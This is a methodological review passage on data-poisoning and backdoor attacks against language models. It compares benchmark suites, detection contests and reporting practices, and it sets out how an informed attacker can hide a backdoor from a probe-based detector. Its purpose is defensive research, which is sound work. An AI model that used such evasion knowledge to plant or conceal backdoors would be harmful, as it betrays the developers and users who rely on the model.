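The study shows that these detectors are fragile, but it doesn't show that unusual training always defeats them. It used one small classifier, RoBERTa-base, and gave the attacker control of the whole training process, which someone who only supplies data doesn't have. Developers' training recipes also vary, so a detector that works only on moderately trained models could fail even if the attacker doesn't try to evade it. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes changed training settings among its four categories of adaptive attack, and tests of detectors could easily include them too.

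### Worst-case and realistic attackers

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to give the attacker. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might not have the clean data or the test set, but argue that defenders should want protection even from an attacker who has both. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) also assumes a strong attacker because its subject is defense.

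The best argument for testing defenses against attackers who know them is that nobody can reliably measure what attackers know. Code is often public, employees change jobs, and a filter may stay in use long after its details have leaked. A defense that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against any attacker with the same poison budget who knows less.

The argument for testing against realistic attackers is that full knowledge can include things no real attacker could know. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) compares an attacker who sees the entire stream of training data, including data that has yet to arrive, with one who sees only past data and can add examples only at certain times. It calls the second more realistic. A developer who judges defenses only against the first could reject one that would stop every real attacker, or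 discard a lot of clean data to guard against an attacker who can see future data. And if the strongest imaginable attacker breaks every defense, testing against that attacker can't help a developer choose between them.

A sensible compromise is to borrow the assumption from cryptography that the attacker knows the algorithm but not the key. A cipher isn't considered broken just because someone with the key can read the message. By this standard, a poisoning defense should work against an attacker who knows its method and settings. Yi and colleagues may keep their probe secret, but they then have to show that an attacker who knows everything else about the defense can't evade it without the probe.

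That requires many possible probes that work about equally well. There is good evidence for this, since even the probe their selection rule ranked last had an AUROC of at least 0.985. An attack prepared for one probe must also fail against others, but they did not test this. Attackers must also be unable to work out the probe, or a way around it, by sending prompts and watching which ones BEAT blocks. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreakers who interact with the defended system might get past it, and leave this for future work.

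The known-probe result is still useful to a developer because it shows what happens if the secret leaks. Papers can report both figures and state what the attacker knew in each case. Papers that introduce attacks need to test them against informed defenders, because a claim that poison is undetectable is convincing only if the defender knew what to look for, as the fully informed judge did in *Phantom Transfer*.

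### Signs of a weak test

Readers can often spot a weak adaptive test even if they couldn't build a better one. One sign is that the researchers never tried the attack without the defense. If the attack also fails without the defense, its failure against the defense doesn't show that the defense works. Another sign is that the test lets the attacker change everything except the feature that the defense detects. A third is that nobody attacked the repaired version of a defense, such as BEAT with 50 tokens.

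An evaluation is also less convincing if the researchers never show that their attack can beat any defense. They can check this by running it against a deliberately weakened version of the defense, for example one with a very lenient cutoff or one whose secret they have revealed to the attacker. If the attack fails even then, its failure against the real defense is little evidence that the defense works. Yi and colleagues' known-probe test is such a check, and it shows that an attacker who knows enough can hide a backdoor from BEAT.

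Sun and colleagues did not change their two versions of the attack after seeing the results, which prevented them from reporting a lucky success. Fixing the attack in advance is good practice in most experiments, but it is a weakness when testing a defense because real attackers learn from their failures. Researchers can instead revise the attack freely and then report only fresh runs of the final version.

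### When to stop

One confirmed successful attack disproves a claim that a defense is robust, but failed attacks can't prove the claim, however many there are. The formula for bounding a success rate after zero observed successes doesn't help, because a researcher's failed attempts are not a random sample of all possible attacks. Researchers have to stop testing at some point, and choosing a stopping rule beforehand makes it harder to stop when the results happen to favor the defense.

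One workable rule is to start by listing the assumptions the defense depends on. BEAT assumes, among other things, that the trigger also affects the model's response to the probe, that the change shows in the first few tokens, and that the attacker doesn't know the probe. Researchers then design at least one attack against each assumption and confirm that it works on an undefended model. They plan at least as many training runs for these attacks as they used to tune the defense. They stop early if an attack succeeds and they can repeat the result with new seeds. Otherwise, they continue until they have tested every assumption and the last half of the runs hasn't meaningfully improved the attacks.

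Plotting the best result so far against the number of runs shows whether the search has leveled off. Suppose the highest attack success rate against the defense is 5% after 10 runs, 12% after 20, 19% after 40 and 27% after 80. The rate is still rising with each doubling, so 27% is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve with more runs. If the figures were 5%, 12%, 13% and 13%, stopping would be reasonable, although someone with a new idea could still do better. At half an hour per run, the 80 runs would take 40 hours on one graphics processor. If a model is too large to retrain that often, researchers can search on a smaller model and test only the most successful attacks on the large one.

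## Benchmark suites for language-model poisoning

Most of the researchers cited so far chose their own models, data and scoring rules, which makes their results hard to compare. A benchmark suite tests many attacks or models with the same procedure, code and data. Contests compare defenses in a similar way, often using test models that the participants have not seen.

Four public suites cover language-model poisoning. BackdoorLLM, ELBA-Bench and PoisonBench appeared at conferences in 2025, and PoisonForge followed in May 2026.

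| | BackdoorLLM | ELBA-Bench | PoisonBench | PoisonForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference learning (DPO) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Trigger | Words and short phrases | Words, phrases, sentences, instructions | Mostly "What do you think?" | None |
| Payload | Wrong labels, slanted sentiment, refusals, harmful answers | Wrong labels, harmful answers, faulty code | Naming a target, worse answers | Naming a target in one task |
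| Budget | 400 poisoned and 400 clean examples (harmful answers) | Not in main text | 3% or 5% of pairs | 10 poisoned per 1,000 clean examples |
| Model sizes (parameters) | 7–70 billion | 7–33 billion | 0.5–32 billion | 2–32 billion |
| Scorer | Not explained for harmful answers | Predicted labels, refusal and pass rates | Name count, reward model | Whole-word search |
| Control | Original model | None beside the fine-tuning attacks | Clean-trained model | Original model |
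| Repeated training | None in main results | None in main results | None in main results | Three data seeds on three models |
| Defenses | Seven | None | None | None, apart from a change to the training loss |
| Adaptive attacks | None | None | None | None |

The table covers only attacks that involve training data. Three of BackdoorLLM's eight attacks edit a model's weights, alter its internal activations or plant misleading examples in the prompt. Five of ELBA-Bench's 12 attacks leave the model unchanged and poison the prompt or the documents it retrieves. The number of attacks in a suite is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly it covers post-training poisoning.

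### The same attack in two suites

In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models with five data-poisoning attacks that differ mainly in their triggers. Average attack success was 82% to 90% when the payload was a refusal, 84% to 90% when it was a harmful answer, and only 33% to 57% when it was slanted sentiment. The trigger "Current year: 2024" made Llama-2-13B refuse 93% of the time but slanted its answers only 13% of the time, so a trigger that works for one payload can fail for another.

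An attack can also have similar success rates on two models but very different effects. With the trigger, the poisoned Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B models gave harmful answers 90% and 89% of the time. Before fine-tuning, Llama did so on 16% of triggered requests and Mistral on 83%, so the attack raised the rate by 74 points for Llama and 6 for Mistral. Its clearest effect on Mistral was to reduce harmful answers *without* the trigger from 84% to 58%, probably because the training data included 400 refusals.

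Liu and colleagues ran some of the same attacks in ELBA-Bench. These are the success rates that the two suites report for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Attack and test | BackdoorLLM | ELBA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, movie reviews | 100% | 51.5% |
| VPI, movie reviews | 95.5% | 81.5% |
| BadNets, harmful requests | 87.9% | 44.0% |
| VPI, harmful requests | 81.8% | 14.8% |

The rates differ by 14 to 67 points even though the model, the test datasets and the names of the attacks are the same. The 51.5% may even mean that the attack failed completely. In BackdoorLLM, the original model already gave the attacker's label to 53.7% of triggered reviews, as would happen if about half of them deserved that label anyway. The two teams implemented the attacks separately, so attacks with the same name may differ in the trigger, the amount of poison, the training recipe or the scoring, and each of these could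 explain part of the gap.

ELBA-Bench also shows how much an attack's rank depends on the task. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, VPI was the weakest of six attacks at eliciting harmful answers (14.8%) and the strongest at eliciting faulty code (96.4%). Liu and colleagues conclude that no trigger design works best everywhere. They also found that fine-tuning attacks usually beat prompt-only attacks on classification. But the fine-tuning attacker in their suite knows the training method and can change the model's parameters, and so has far more control than someone who only supplies data.

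### Defenses that work on one payload

BackdoorLLM is the only one of the four suites that compares defenses. Li and colleagues tested six defenses on Llama-2-7B-Chat by measuring how often the payload still appeared. Among these, CROW trains the model to keep its internal layers consistent with one another, and CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens while the model writes. The undefended rate given below for harmful answers comes from the suite's main results, because the rate listed with the defenses appears to belong to a different task.

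| Defense | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Removing half of the weights | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

Five of the six defenses had almost no effect on harmful answers. One of these five was CROW, which had nearly eliminated the refusals. Li and colleagues think the refusal backdoor is easier to remove because it always produces the same sentence, whereas harmful answers vary with the request. A seventh defense, which used GPT-4 to spot prompts containing a trigger, performed poorly on the refusal attacks.

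A researcher who tested only refusals would have concluded that CROW solves the problem. This comparison is probably the suite's most useful result, although it covers only one model and uses attacks that were not adapted to any defense.

### What PoisonBench and PoisonForge measure

In PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues poisoned preference data for 22 models. In one set of attacks, they tried to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Average success ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 points above a control trained on clean data. In another set, they swapped the better and worse answers in some pairs to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on the reward model's scale, but honesty fell by at most 12.

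Fu and colleagues also report a "log-linear" relationship between the poison rate and the share of answers that mention the target. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, they fitted

log f = 143.37 × r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers and r is the poison rate. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The formula implies otherwise. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it predicts that f rises from 0.061% to 0.070%, which nobody would notice. Nor can such a formula hold at every rate, because f can't exceed 100%. The version fitted to Trump predicts that 189% of answers will mention him at the suite's usual rate of 3%.

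In PoisonForge, whose attacks use no trigger, Sun and colleagues compared planting one fixed word with planting any member of a category. With five mentions per example, the category version worked better than the fixed one when the planted words were years (77.9% against 64.5%), but much worse when they were people's names (12.7% against 50.4%).

The outputs suggest that this happened because the models learned a rule for years, which was to mention one from the allowed range, but memorized names. The ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, most of which were not in those examples. With names, the models mostly repeated the two or three that were common in the poisoned examples. A test with a single fixed target would not have revealed this difference between learning a rule and memorizing examples.

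### What one score hides

PoisonBench's overall score for a model is its average attack success multiplied by its average stealthiness, which measures how closely the model matches the control when the trigger is absent. For attacks that plant mentions, 19 of the 22 models have an average stealthiness above 98%, so multiplying by it barely changes the score, and ranking the models by overall score gives the same order as ranking them by attack success alone. For attacks that worsen answers, the two rankings differ only in the order of three pairs of nearly tied models.

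Averaging over targets hides much larger differences:

| Model | Tesla | Starbucks | Trump | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 14.3 | 86.1 | 64.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen-1.5-4B | 58.9 | 32.8 | 7.3 | 48.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral | 4.2 | 86.1 | 27.9 | 14.5 | 33.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |

Llama-3-8B looks far more vulnerable than Qwen-1.5-4B when the target is Trump, and far less vulnerable when it is Tesla. With a different set of four targets, the models' ranking by average could easily change. Fu and colleagues suggest that an attack's success may depend on how often a clean model mentions the target.

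The trigger matters at least as much. Replacing "What do you think?" with "SUDO" raised Llama-3-8B's score for Tesla from 5.6 to 96.6. The original score therefore mostly reflects how hard that association was to learn rather than how well the model resists poisoning in general.

The overall score also doesn't measure the quality of the answers that contain the payload. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Qwen-1.5-14B won 58% of these comparisons on helpfulness when trained on clean data, but only 26% after the Trump attack. This attack still received one of the highest scores in the benchmark, although an advertiser or propagandist might not want a model that delivers the message in noticeably worse answers.

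PoisonForge's leaderboard lists mean and maximum attack success rates separately, and the two can rank models differently. Gemma-2-2B has a higher mean than Qwen-3-4B (38.4% against 33.7%), but Qwen has the higher maximum (84.9% against 72.9%). Which model is safer depends on whether the attacker can find the best configuration.

### The 2024 search for planted strings

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes an early contest that tested whether defenders could recover a trigger from a finished model. The team trained five copies of Llama-2-7B with reinforcement learning, each with a different secret string that unlocked harmful answers, and poisoned 25% of the preference data to make the backdoors strong. For each model, contestants had to find a string that made its answers as harmful as possible, according to a reward model that gives harmful answers lower scores.

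The average rewards for the five models added up to 12.0 with no string and −37.7 with the planted strings. The three best of the 12 entries reached −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4. One team recovered the string "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly.

However, because all five models came from the same original, the two leading teams could compare how each model represented every token and look for unusual changes. A real defender would probably have only the suspect model, with no related models to compare it with. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this and call for methods that don't need related models. The third-place result is a better guide to what was possible without this comparison.

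A low reward also didn't prove that a team had found the backdoor. For one model, the winning team's string produced more harmful answers than the planted one, although the two shared no tokens. A later contest on code-generating models, described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), separately scored how closely the recovered triggers matched the real ones and how often they produced the malicious code.

### Anti-BAD and the geometric mean

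Contestants in the Anti-BAD Challenge, held for the 2026 edition of the same conference, had to repair poisoned models without the training data, a clean copy or any knowledge of the trigger. The challenge had two tasks each in text generation, classification and multilingual classification. According to its *Competition Rules*, a method had to finish within 24 hours on one GPU in the test phase, and each team could submit at most five entries per track.

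The leaderboard score for each task is the geometric mean of utility and mitigation:

score = √(utility × mitigation)

If mitigation is 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR), three invented defenses would score as follows:

| Defense | Utility | ASR | Mitigation | Geometric mean | Utility − ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 70% | 81.5 | 65 |
| B | 70% | 5% | 95% | 81.5 | 65 |
| C | 82% | 18% | 82% | 82.0 | 64 |

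The geometric mean is better than an ordinary average at penalizing a model that never answers anything. Such a model has perfect mitigation and no utility, so it scores 0 instead of 50. But A and B get the same score, even though A leaves a backdoor that works almost a third of the time and B fails on 30% of ordinary inputs. A developer would prefer B if the payload leaked customers' data, but A might be the better choice if the payload mentioned a brand.

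The last column shows the formula given in the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, which differs from the one on the leaderboard. C ranks first by the geometric mean and last by the difference, so contestants need to know which formula will be used before they choose a method.

In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) results, announced in February, the winning team, AIST_ICT, averaged 90.98 over the six tasks, while a reference model trained on clean data averaged 87.45. The higher score doesn't mean that the repaired models were safer than models that had never been poisoned. A clean classifier's mistakes sometimes match the attacker's label, which lowers its mitigation score. A repaired model can also beat the reference by performing better on ordinary inputs.

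The organizers' baseline averages the weights of the several poisoned models supplied for a task, so, as in the 2024 contest, it requires several related models. It beat the clean reference on both generation tasks, and no team beat it by more than 0.8 points on either. The generation tasks therefore did little to distinguish better methods from worse ones, and the ranking depended largely on the classification and multilingual tasks.

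### TrojAI and the bias toward strong backdoors

TrojAI was a research program on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Contestants submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on models the contestants could not inspect. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that searching for an input that sets off the backdoor was arguably the most successful approach. Looking for statistical oddities in a model's weights was faster but worked less well on large models. Methods developed for images needed significant rework before they could be used on text, and nobody found a way to remove a backdoor and be certain it was gone.

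The report calls traditional detection methods for large language models "obsolete and computationally infeasible". That seems to conflict with the program's own language-model round, in which four teams' detectors separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. The detectors probably succeeded because the backdoors in that round were easy to detect. Each had one fixed string as its trigger and another as its payload, whereas a real attacker could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

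The testers had also included only poisoned models on which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When they later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with weaker backdoors, performance varied widely. In an earlier round on question answering, however, the typical detector lost less than 0.05 in AUROC on weaker backdoors. Twelve models are too few to settle the matter, but a perfect score on backdoors that work 95% of the time doesn't guarantee success against those that work half the time. Such weaker backdoors may still be enough for an attacker who can reach many users.

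Results also depended on where the payload appeared in the poisoned training text. The testers trained simple classifiers to recognize from a model's internal activations when a known trigger was active. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.998 if the payload had directly followed the trigger in training, but 0.865 if it could appear anywhere later in the text. A suite that uses only the first arrangement will make this kind of detection look almost perfect.

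### Tuning to a public test

Once a suite is public, researchers can adjust a defense until it does well on that suite's triggers and payloads. Even if they don't intend to cheat, the best of the many settings they try may score highest partly by luck or because it suits those particular attacks. Li and colleagues, for example, tuned BackdoorLLM's temperature defense separately for each payload.

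Hidden test models reduce this problem, and Anti-BAD used new ones for its final phase. Comparing the two phases might seem to reveal which teams had tuned their methods too closely to the public models, but the reference scores show why a drop alone is not enough:

| | Classification task 1, development | Classification task 1, test | Multilingual task 2, development | Multilingual task 2, test |
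|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 90.4 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 71.1 |
| Weight-averaging baseline | 89.9 | 75.7 | 89.6 | 62.4 |
| AIST_ICT (first place) | 94.5 | 95.5 | 92.5 | 76.2 |
| ibaharul (fourth place) | 88.7 | 79.5 | 86.5 | 71.3 |

The clean reference lost 20 points on the multilingual task, so the new task itself was harder. On the classification task, the reference lost only two points, while the baseline lost 14 and the fourth-place team lost nine. Since the baseline fell so far, the new backdoors were most likely harder for such methods to remove. The winner's result is the most impressive in the table because its method did slightly better on models it had not been developed on.

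### Aging models

BackdoorLLM's main results on poisoned data use Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024. ELBA-Bench uses models of a similar age, and even PoisonForge's newest models date from 2025. Reusing old models lets researchers compare a new attack with earlier ones, but the results may not apply to the models people use now.

Even successive versions of one model can differ sharply in their vulnerability to the same attack. In PoisonBench, the attack that planted mentions of immigration scored 64.1 on Llama-3-8B and 0.75 on Llama-3.1-8B. A test of whether poisoning makes a model give harmful answers means little for Mistral, which has weak safety training and already gives them 83% of the time. A suite's maintainers could keep one or two old models as a fixed reference and replace the rest every year. They would also have to rerun the old attacks on the new models,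 since a higher score could otherwise come from either a better attack or a more vulnerable model.

### What the suites have gained and what they leave out

Standardization has allowed some comparisons that separate papers could not support. Li and colleagues ran each defense on the same attacks, so they could show that how well a defense works depends on the payload. By changing one thing at a time, PoisonBench found differences between targets, and PoisonForge found differences between fixed words and categories. Publishing full tables also lets readers notice mistakes, such as the misplaced baseline in BackdoorLLM's defense results.

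The suites are still not comparable with one another, and even specialists can lose track of what each contains. BackdoorLLM tests seven defenses and varies the number of poisoned examples from 100 to 400. Attack success was already 81% to 86% with 100 examples. *ToxScreen* (2026), a newer benchmark for detecting poisoned models and recovering their triggers, nevertheless describes BackdoorLLM as neither testing defenses nor varying the poison rate.

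The largest gap is that none of the four suites or three competitions tests filtering by having a defender remove suspicious examples from a mixed dataset and then retraining a model on what remains. Developers who control their own training would probably try this defense first. The suites could support such a test, since their designers know exactly which examples they poisoned.

Sanderson and colleagues found that a developer's later training can suppress or revive a backdoor, but none of the suites measures the effects of poisoned fine-tuning data after such training. Only the 2024 contest used a poisoned reward signal in reinforcement learning, at a poison rate few attackers could reach.

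Current suites also omit attackers who adapt to a defense, users who poison a model through votes, and agents that can act on a planted command. None includes poison like that of Draganov and colleagues, in which no single example reveals the preference that the poison teaches.

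## How published studies fall short and what a full report contains

Benchmark suites standardize some choices, but most poisoning results come from papers whose authors decide what to measure and report. Several reviews have counted how often such papers leave out information readers need.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 security papers

In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues looked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security, published at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two members of a 15-person team judged each paper independently, then resolved their disagreements. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the team found.

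The sample covers language-model security in general. About half the papers study the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest use models for tasks such as finding software bugs. The review gives no separate figures for poisoning.

Five of the pitfalls bear directly on poisoning experiments. The counts include papers that the reviewers considered only partly or probably affected, and kappa measures the reviewers' agreement beyond chance:

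| Pitfall | Papers affected | Of these, discussed it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity: the exact model version is missing | 62 (86%) | 0 | 0.69 |
| Leakage: test data may have been in the training data | 47 (65%) | 10 | 0.28 |
| Surrogate fallacy: claims extend to models nobody tested | 34 (47%) | 5 | 0.27 |
| Prompt sensitivity: one fixed or generic prompt | 23 (32%) | 5 | 0.77 |
| Labels from a language model that nobody checked | 15 (21%) | 9 | 0.72 |

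The counts for leakage and the surrogate fallacy are the least certain, because reviewers often disagreed about them. In 27 of the 47 leakage cases, the reviewers had no direct evidence but judged leakage likely, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. When Evertz and colleagues asked seven models to complete 100 software-change descriptions from one well-known dataset, no model reproduced any of them. The 65% figure for leakage may therefore be too high. But leakage has a large effect where it occurs. Adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised a bug detector's F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11.

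The reviewers failed a paper on model versions if it omitted even one detail, such as the numerical precision of the weights. Such details can greatly affect results. Evertz and colleagues instructed models to keep a key secret and then tried 1,000 attack prompts on each. The attacks extracted the key from two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.6% and 16.1% of the time, and from two distributors' copies of CodeLlama, both compressed to 4 bits, 15.5% and 58.2% of the time. These attacks used prompts rather than poisoning, but a poisoning study that names its starting model only as "CodeLlama" leaves the same uncertainty about its baseline.

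### Poisoning attacks on other models

The surrogate fallacy is easy to commit in poisoning research because retraining many models is expensive. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reran several published attacks on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and some of the original conclusions did not hold for these models.

One original study poisoned training data in one or two languages and reported that the payload then appeared in other languages, usually more than 90% of the time. In the rerun, the payload did not appear in another language in any of 24 tests. This does not show that small models prevent the transfer, because Llama-3B, for instance, produced the English payload in at most 1% of English answers, which left almost nothing to transfer.

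Another study tested only Llama-2-7B-Chat and concluded that its backdoor resists further safety training. The rerun applied extra training on 50 refusals to five models. Attack success fell from 56% to 6% on an instruction-tuned Qwen model and rose by 2 to 8 points on the other four. The survey treats some of these rises as real, but there were only 50 test requests, so each rise amounts to one to four answers. After the extra training, one of the four models also complied with every harmful request that had *no* trigger, up from 10%, so its 100% success rate with the trigger is no longer evidence of a backdoor.

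A third attack was meant to make models write negatively about Joe Biden. When Li and colleagues reran it, none of the answers about him were negative and about 70% were positive. They used GPT-5.1 both to write the poisoned examples and to judge the answers, whereas the original study used older models for both. Either change could explain the reversal. Human labels for a sample of the poisoned examples and a sample of the answers would show which one did.

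### Reviews of poisoning and backdoor papers

The systematic review by Fendley and colleagues is closer to the subject, since all 65 papers it covers describe poisoning attacks on language models. Besides the conflicting uses of "stealth" and "poisoning", the reviewers found few metrics that work across tasks. Researchers commonly consider an attack to work if its success rate is above 90%, although the amount of poison needed to reach that rate varies between datasets. Many also don't state whether the attacker knows what the finished model will be used for, so the reviewers had to infer this from the experiments and ask that future papers include it.

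The formulas the review proposes for its metrics also need checking. It defines "human label disagreement" with a function that equals 1 when the label *matches* a person's, so the formula counts agreements. Someone who copied it would report the opposite of what the name suggests.

The largest count of what defense studies report comes from *SoK*, which covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, mostly on image models. Fewer than half report accuracy on clean inputs, only nine report how stealthy the attacks were, and most do not discuss how the defense affects a model without a backdoor. About 58% consider an adaptive attacker, although the survey's introduction says that defenses are "almost never" tested against one. The count is the better guide to how common such tests are, but it does not measure how strong they were.

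### Auditing an invented abstract

An abstract could truthfully report "99% success at 1% poison, no loss on MMLU, our defense cuts it to 0%" even if the attack were weak and the defense poor.

A full report of a 99% attack success rate also gives the rate for a control model trained on clean data and tested on the same triggered inputs. It gives a second rate, on inputs unlike those in the poisoned examples, to show how far the attack reaches. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, poison rates of up to 10% produced some successes on familiar kinds of task but none on unfamiliar ones. To measure this reach, *ToxScreen* tests one of its attacks on 100 prompts from each of six sources, three of which were not used in training or in choosing the models.

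A study that reports "1% poison" without the size of the dataset doesn't show how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. A full report gives that number and the number of epochs.

Studies that report only "no loss on MMLU" leave out how often the model produces the attacker's payload when nobody uses the trigger. A full report should include that rate, measured on a few thousand ordinary requests. Li and colleagues give an extreme example from an attack on software agents in which half the training examples were poisoned. One model followed instructions correctly on 100% of clean inputs, by the survey's measure, and also produced the attacker's malicious command on 100% of them.

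The claim about the defense has two gaps. One is how much the defense harms a model that has no backdoor, which a report can show by giving a clean-trained model's utility before and after the defense. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measured this on image classifiers trained with ten or fewer poisoned images, too few to create a backdoor. Seven of eight defenses lowered accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined the models. On average, the seven lowered accuracy by 2.34 points on backdoored models and 1.98 points on clean ones, so a developer would lose most of that accuracy even if the data was never poisoned. None of the six evaluation protocols that the researchers audited includes this test.

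Studies can also fall short in their choice of attacks to test a defense against. The most important result to report is the highest success rate that remains after an adaptive attack, along with the number of answers and training runs behind it. Even among static attacks, the choice of attack can determine whether a defense looks effective. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) tested defenses on a Qwen model that sorts news articles. BEEAR cut attack success to between 7% and 16% when the poisoned examples had wrong labels, but left it at 87% to 91% when the labels were correct. RepGuard showed the opposite pattern, leaving attack success at 89% to 95% with wrong labels and 19% to 30% with correct ones.

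With the gaps filled, the abstract would be less impressive than the original, but a developer could use it. It might read: "In five training runs, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 made the model comply with 97–100% of triggered requests from an unseen source. Control models trained on clean data complied with 2–5%. Without the trigger, the poisoned model produced the payload in 0.2% of ordinary answers. With the defense, this attack succeeded at most 1% of the time, and one designed to evade the defense succeeded 38% of the time. The defense lowered clean models' accuracy by 1.5 points."

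### What to report

A full report would contain the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, source, numerical precision, date of access |
| Training | Stages, method, learning rate, epochs, tokens that count toward the loss |
| Poison | Count, size of the whole dataset, share of tokens |
| Attacker | What they can change and what they know |
| Test inputs | Source, number, similarity to the poisoned examples |
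| Attack success | Payload rates for poisoned and clean-trained models, with and without the trigger |
| Side effects | Utility, false trigger rate, near-trigger accuracy, spillover rate |
| Scoring | Rule or judge version, its prompt, its errors against human labels |
| Repetition | Number of training runs, what each seed changes, every run's result |
| Defense | Settings, how the researchers chose them, clean data used, running time |
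| Defense results | Success left by static and adaptive attacks, effect on clean models |
| Files | Code, data where release is safe, and the models' answers |

For an attack without a trigger, the rates with and without it become rates on the targeted topic or task and on others.

The table should include the amount of clean data available to the defender because it can change how much a defense appears to lower a model's scores. In tests by Xu and colleagues, removing parts of the network and then retraining it lowered clean models' scores by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. Publishing the models' answers lets other researchers rescore them with a different judge, and doing so might have explained the reversed result about Biden.

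Many of these items require no additional training, so a small budget is a poor reason to omit them. Researchers can test near triggers, unfamiliar prompts and ordinary requests on models they already have, and people can check a few hundred of the judge's decisions in a day or two.

### How many training runs this takes

The number of training runs depends on the conditions and the seeds. The data can be clean, contain a static attack or contain an adaptive one, and the researchers can train with or without the defense. That makes six conditions, not eight, because clean data contains no attack that could be static or adaptive. With five seeds each:

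| Training data | Without defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 runs | 5 runs |
| Static attack | 5 runs | 5 runs |
| Adaptive attack | 5 runs | 5 runs |

The total is 30 runs for one model, one payload and one defense. At half an hour each, as in *PoisonForge*, they would take 15 hours on one graphics processor. Testing a defense that repairs finished models takes only 15 full training runs, since the researchers can apply it to copies of the undefended models. Testing a filter takes all 30, plus ten in which the researchers randomly remove as many examples from the two poisoned datasets as the filter did. Using two models and two payloads would quadruple each of these totals.

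Developing the adaptive attack can take longer than the main experiment. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that its method for choosing which examples to poison takes about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark. That is about five times the 15 hours above, although the two set-ups differ. The paper also warns that testing defenses only against randomly chosen poison can greatly underestimate a model's vulnerability.

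A small laboratory could drop the adaptive attack and use three seeds. Four conditions with three seeds each take 12 runs, or six hours. These runs can still show that the attack works on the tested model, that the defense sharply reduces the attack's effect, and roughly how much the defense degrades a clean model. They can't show that the defense withstands attackers who know about it, rank defenses whose results are close, or show that the defense works in nearly every training run. Five seeds are also too few for that last claim, because showing with 95% confidence that a defense fails in fewer than 10% of training runs takes 29 successes in 29 runs.

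If the paper's main contribution is a defense, it may be better to use the same 12 runs to test all six conditions with two seeds each. An adaptive attack that succeeds in both runs is enough to refute a claim of robustness, and the laboratory learns this before publishing. If the attack fails, two runs provide little evidence of robustness, and the paper should claim only that this attempt did not work.

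The smallest useful study has six runs on one model, three with poisoned data and three with clean data, all without a defense. It can show that the attack is possible on that model, but it can't support claims about any defense. Results from one model also can't support claims about language models in general, however many seeds the researchers use.
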